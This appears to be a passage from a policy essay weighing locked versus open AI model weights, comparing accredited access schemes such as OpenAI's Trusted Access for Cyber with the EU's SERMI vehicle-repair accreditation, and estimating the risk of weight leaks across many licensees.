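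The strength of the case for locking a model depends on how much the model adds to existing dangers. In a 2024 paper on open models, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues called this the marginal risk and argued that studies should compare a model with alternatives such as a web search or a closed model. By that standard, locking a model would achieve little if several models already in circulation are at least as capable, but it could achieve a great deal if the model is the first to give a novice substantial help with a weapon.

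Opponents of locks argue that people lose more from them than a list of permitted uses suggests. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, and outside teams found the flaws in several tamper-resistant models only because they could attack the models directly. A hospital may want to adapt a model to its patients' records without sending those records to another company. A community whose language has few speakers may find that no provider considers it worth serving. Opponents of locks see modifying a model as a normal part of using it, much like repairing a car you own.

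Controlled access also affects competition. A provider can raise its prices or withdraw the model on which a customer has built a product, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. The Court of Justice was worried about this kind of power when it warned that vehicle manufacturers could make access impossible in practice. A safety rule written by the provider alone could also serve its commercial interests, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety required it.

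Tests of TAR and similar defences showed that tamper resistance built into a model's weights can also hinder honest users, by making the model worse at harmless tasks or harder to adapt.

Hosted fine-tuning could replace some of these freedoms. It should serve most companies that only want a model to follow their style or know their products, and providers can give researchers deeper access under supervision. It does much less for a hospital that will not share its records, and almost nothing for a firm that wants to be independent of the provider. The remaining losses seem acceptable for the few models that could contribute to mass casualties, but they are much harder to justify for an ordinary model that can draft letters and summarise documents.

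### Accredited access to AI models

SERMI offers a possible compromise, which is to give extra access to people who can show a legitimate need. OpenAI has tried something similar in computer security, where defenders and attackers often ask the same questions. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and later added further tiers for users who verified more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

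Individuals must verify their identity with government documents. Since September 2026 they must also log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Those who don't comply return to standard access. Any such scheme makes trusted accounts worth stealing, and the passkey rule addresses that weakness. Organisations accept additional contract terms in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and divides it into Blue and Red tiers.

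| | SERMI | OpenAI's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the user | An accredited inspection company | OpenAI |
| Where the approval is valid | With many manufacturers | With OpenAI |
| What the user gets | Information for security-related repairs | Hosted models with fewer restrictions |
| Check on each job | The technician confirms who owns the car | OpenAI can monitor requests |

The programme shows that an AI company can tie stronger capabilities to a verified identity and later withdraw them, but it is less clear whether this keeps misusers out. An identity check doesn't establish what someone intends to do, and a request to find flaws in software may look the same whether or not the software's owner has agreed to it. A technician can at least ask for a car's registration papers. OpenAI gave American and British government institutes access to one of the programme's models, GPT-5.4-Cyber,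 to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards, but this doesn't test the procedure for choosing the model's users.

Leaving that procedure to the provider also creates the conflict of interest that SERMI avoids. OpenAI could reject a competitor or a researcher who has criticised it, perhaps without its staff realising that this was the reason. An independent body could check applicants once for several providers. The EU's rule on suspensions would also be worth copying, because a security researcher who loses access during an investigation needs an answer within days.

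The EU rules require more for deeper changes to a vehicle, and a regulator or an industry body could also take this approach to fine-tuning. A company that wants a model to answer in its house style would need little more than an account and an automatic check of its data. One that wants the model to refuse less often, for example to test hospital networks for weaknesses, would need accreditation for itself and the staff involved, and its permission would expire. In both cases, the provider would log the work and test the result. Because training can have unexpected effects, the provider would have to classify jobs by how the finished model behaves as well as by what the customer asked for. Vehicle repairs are easier to classify because mechanics know in advance that, for example, resetting a service light will not affect the brakes.

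Such a scheme works much less well if accredited users receive the weights. Suppose that 1,000 firms each hold a copy and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63 percent within a year. With 50 firms it is about 5 percent. A trust centre can revoke a corrupt technician's SERMI certificate, but nobody can revoke a leaked model. For the most dangerous models, accreditation therefore makes more sense as a condition for using and fine-tuning them on the provider's servers than as a condition for downloading them.
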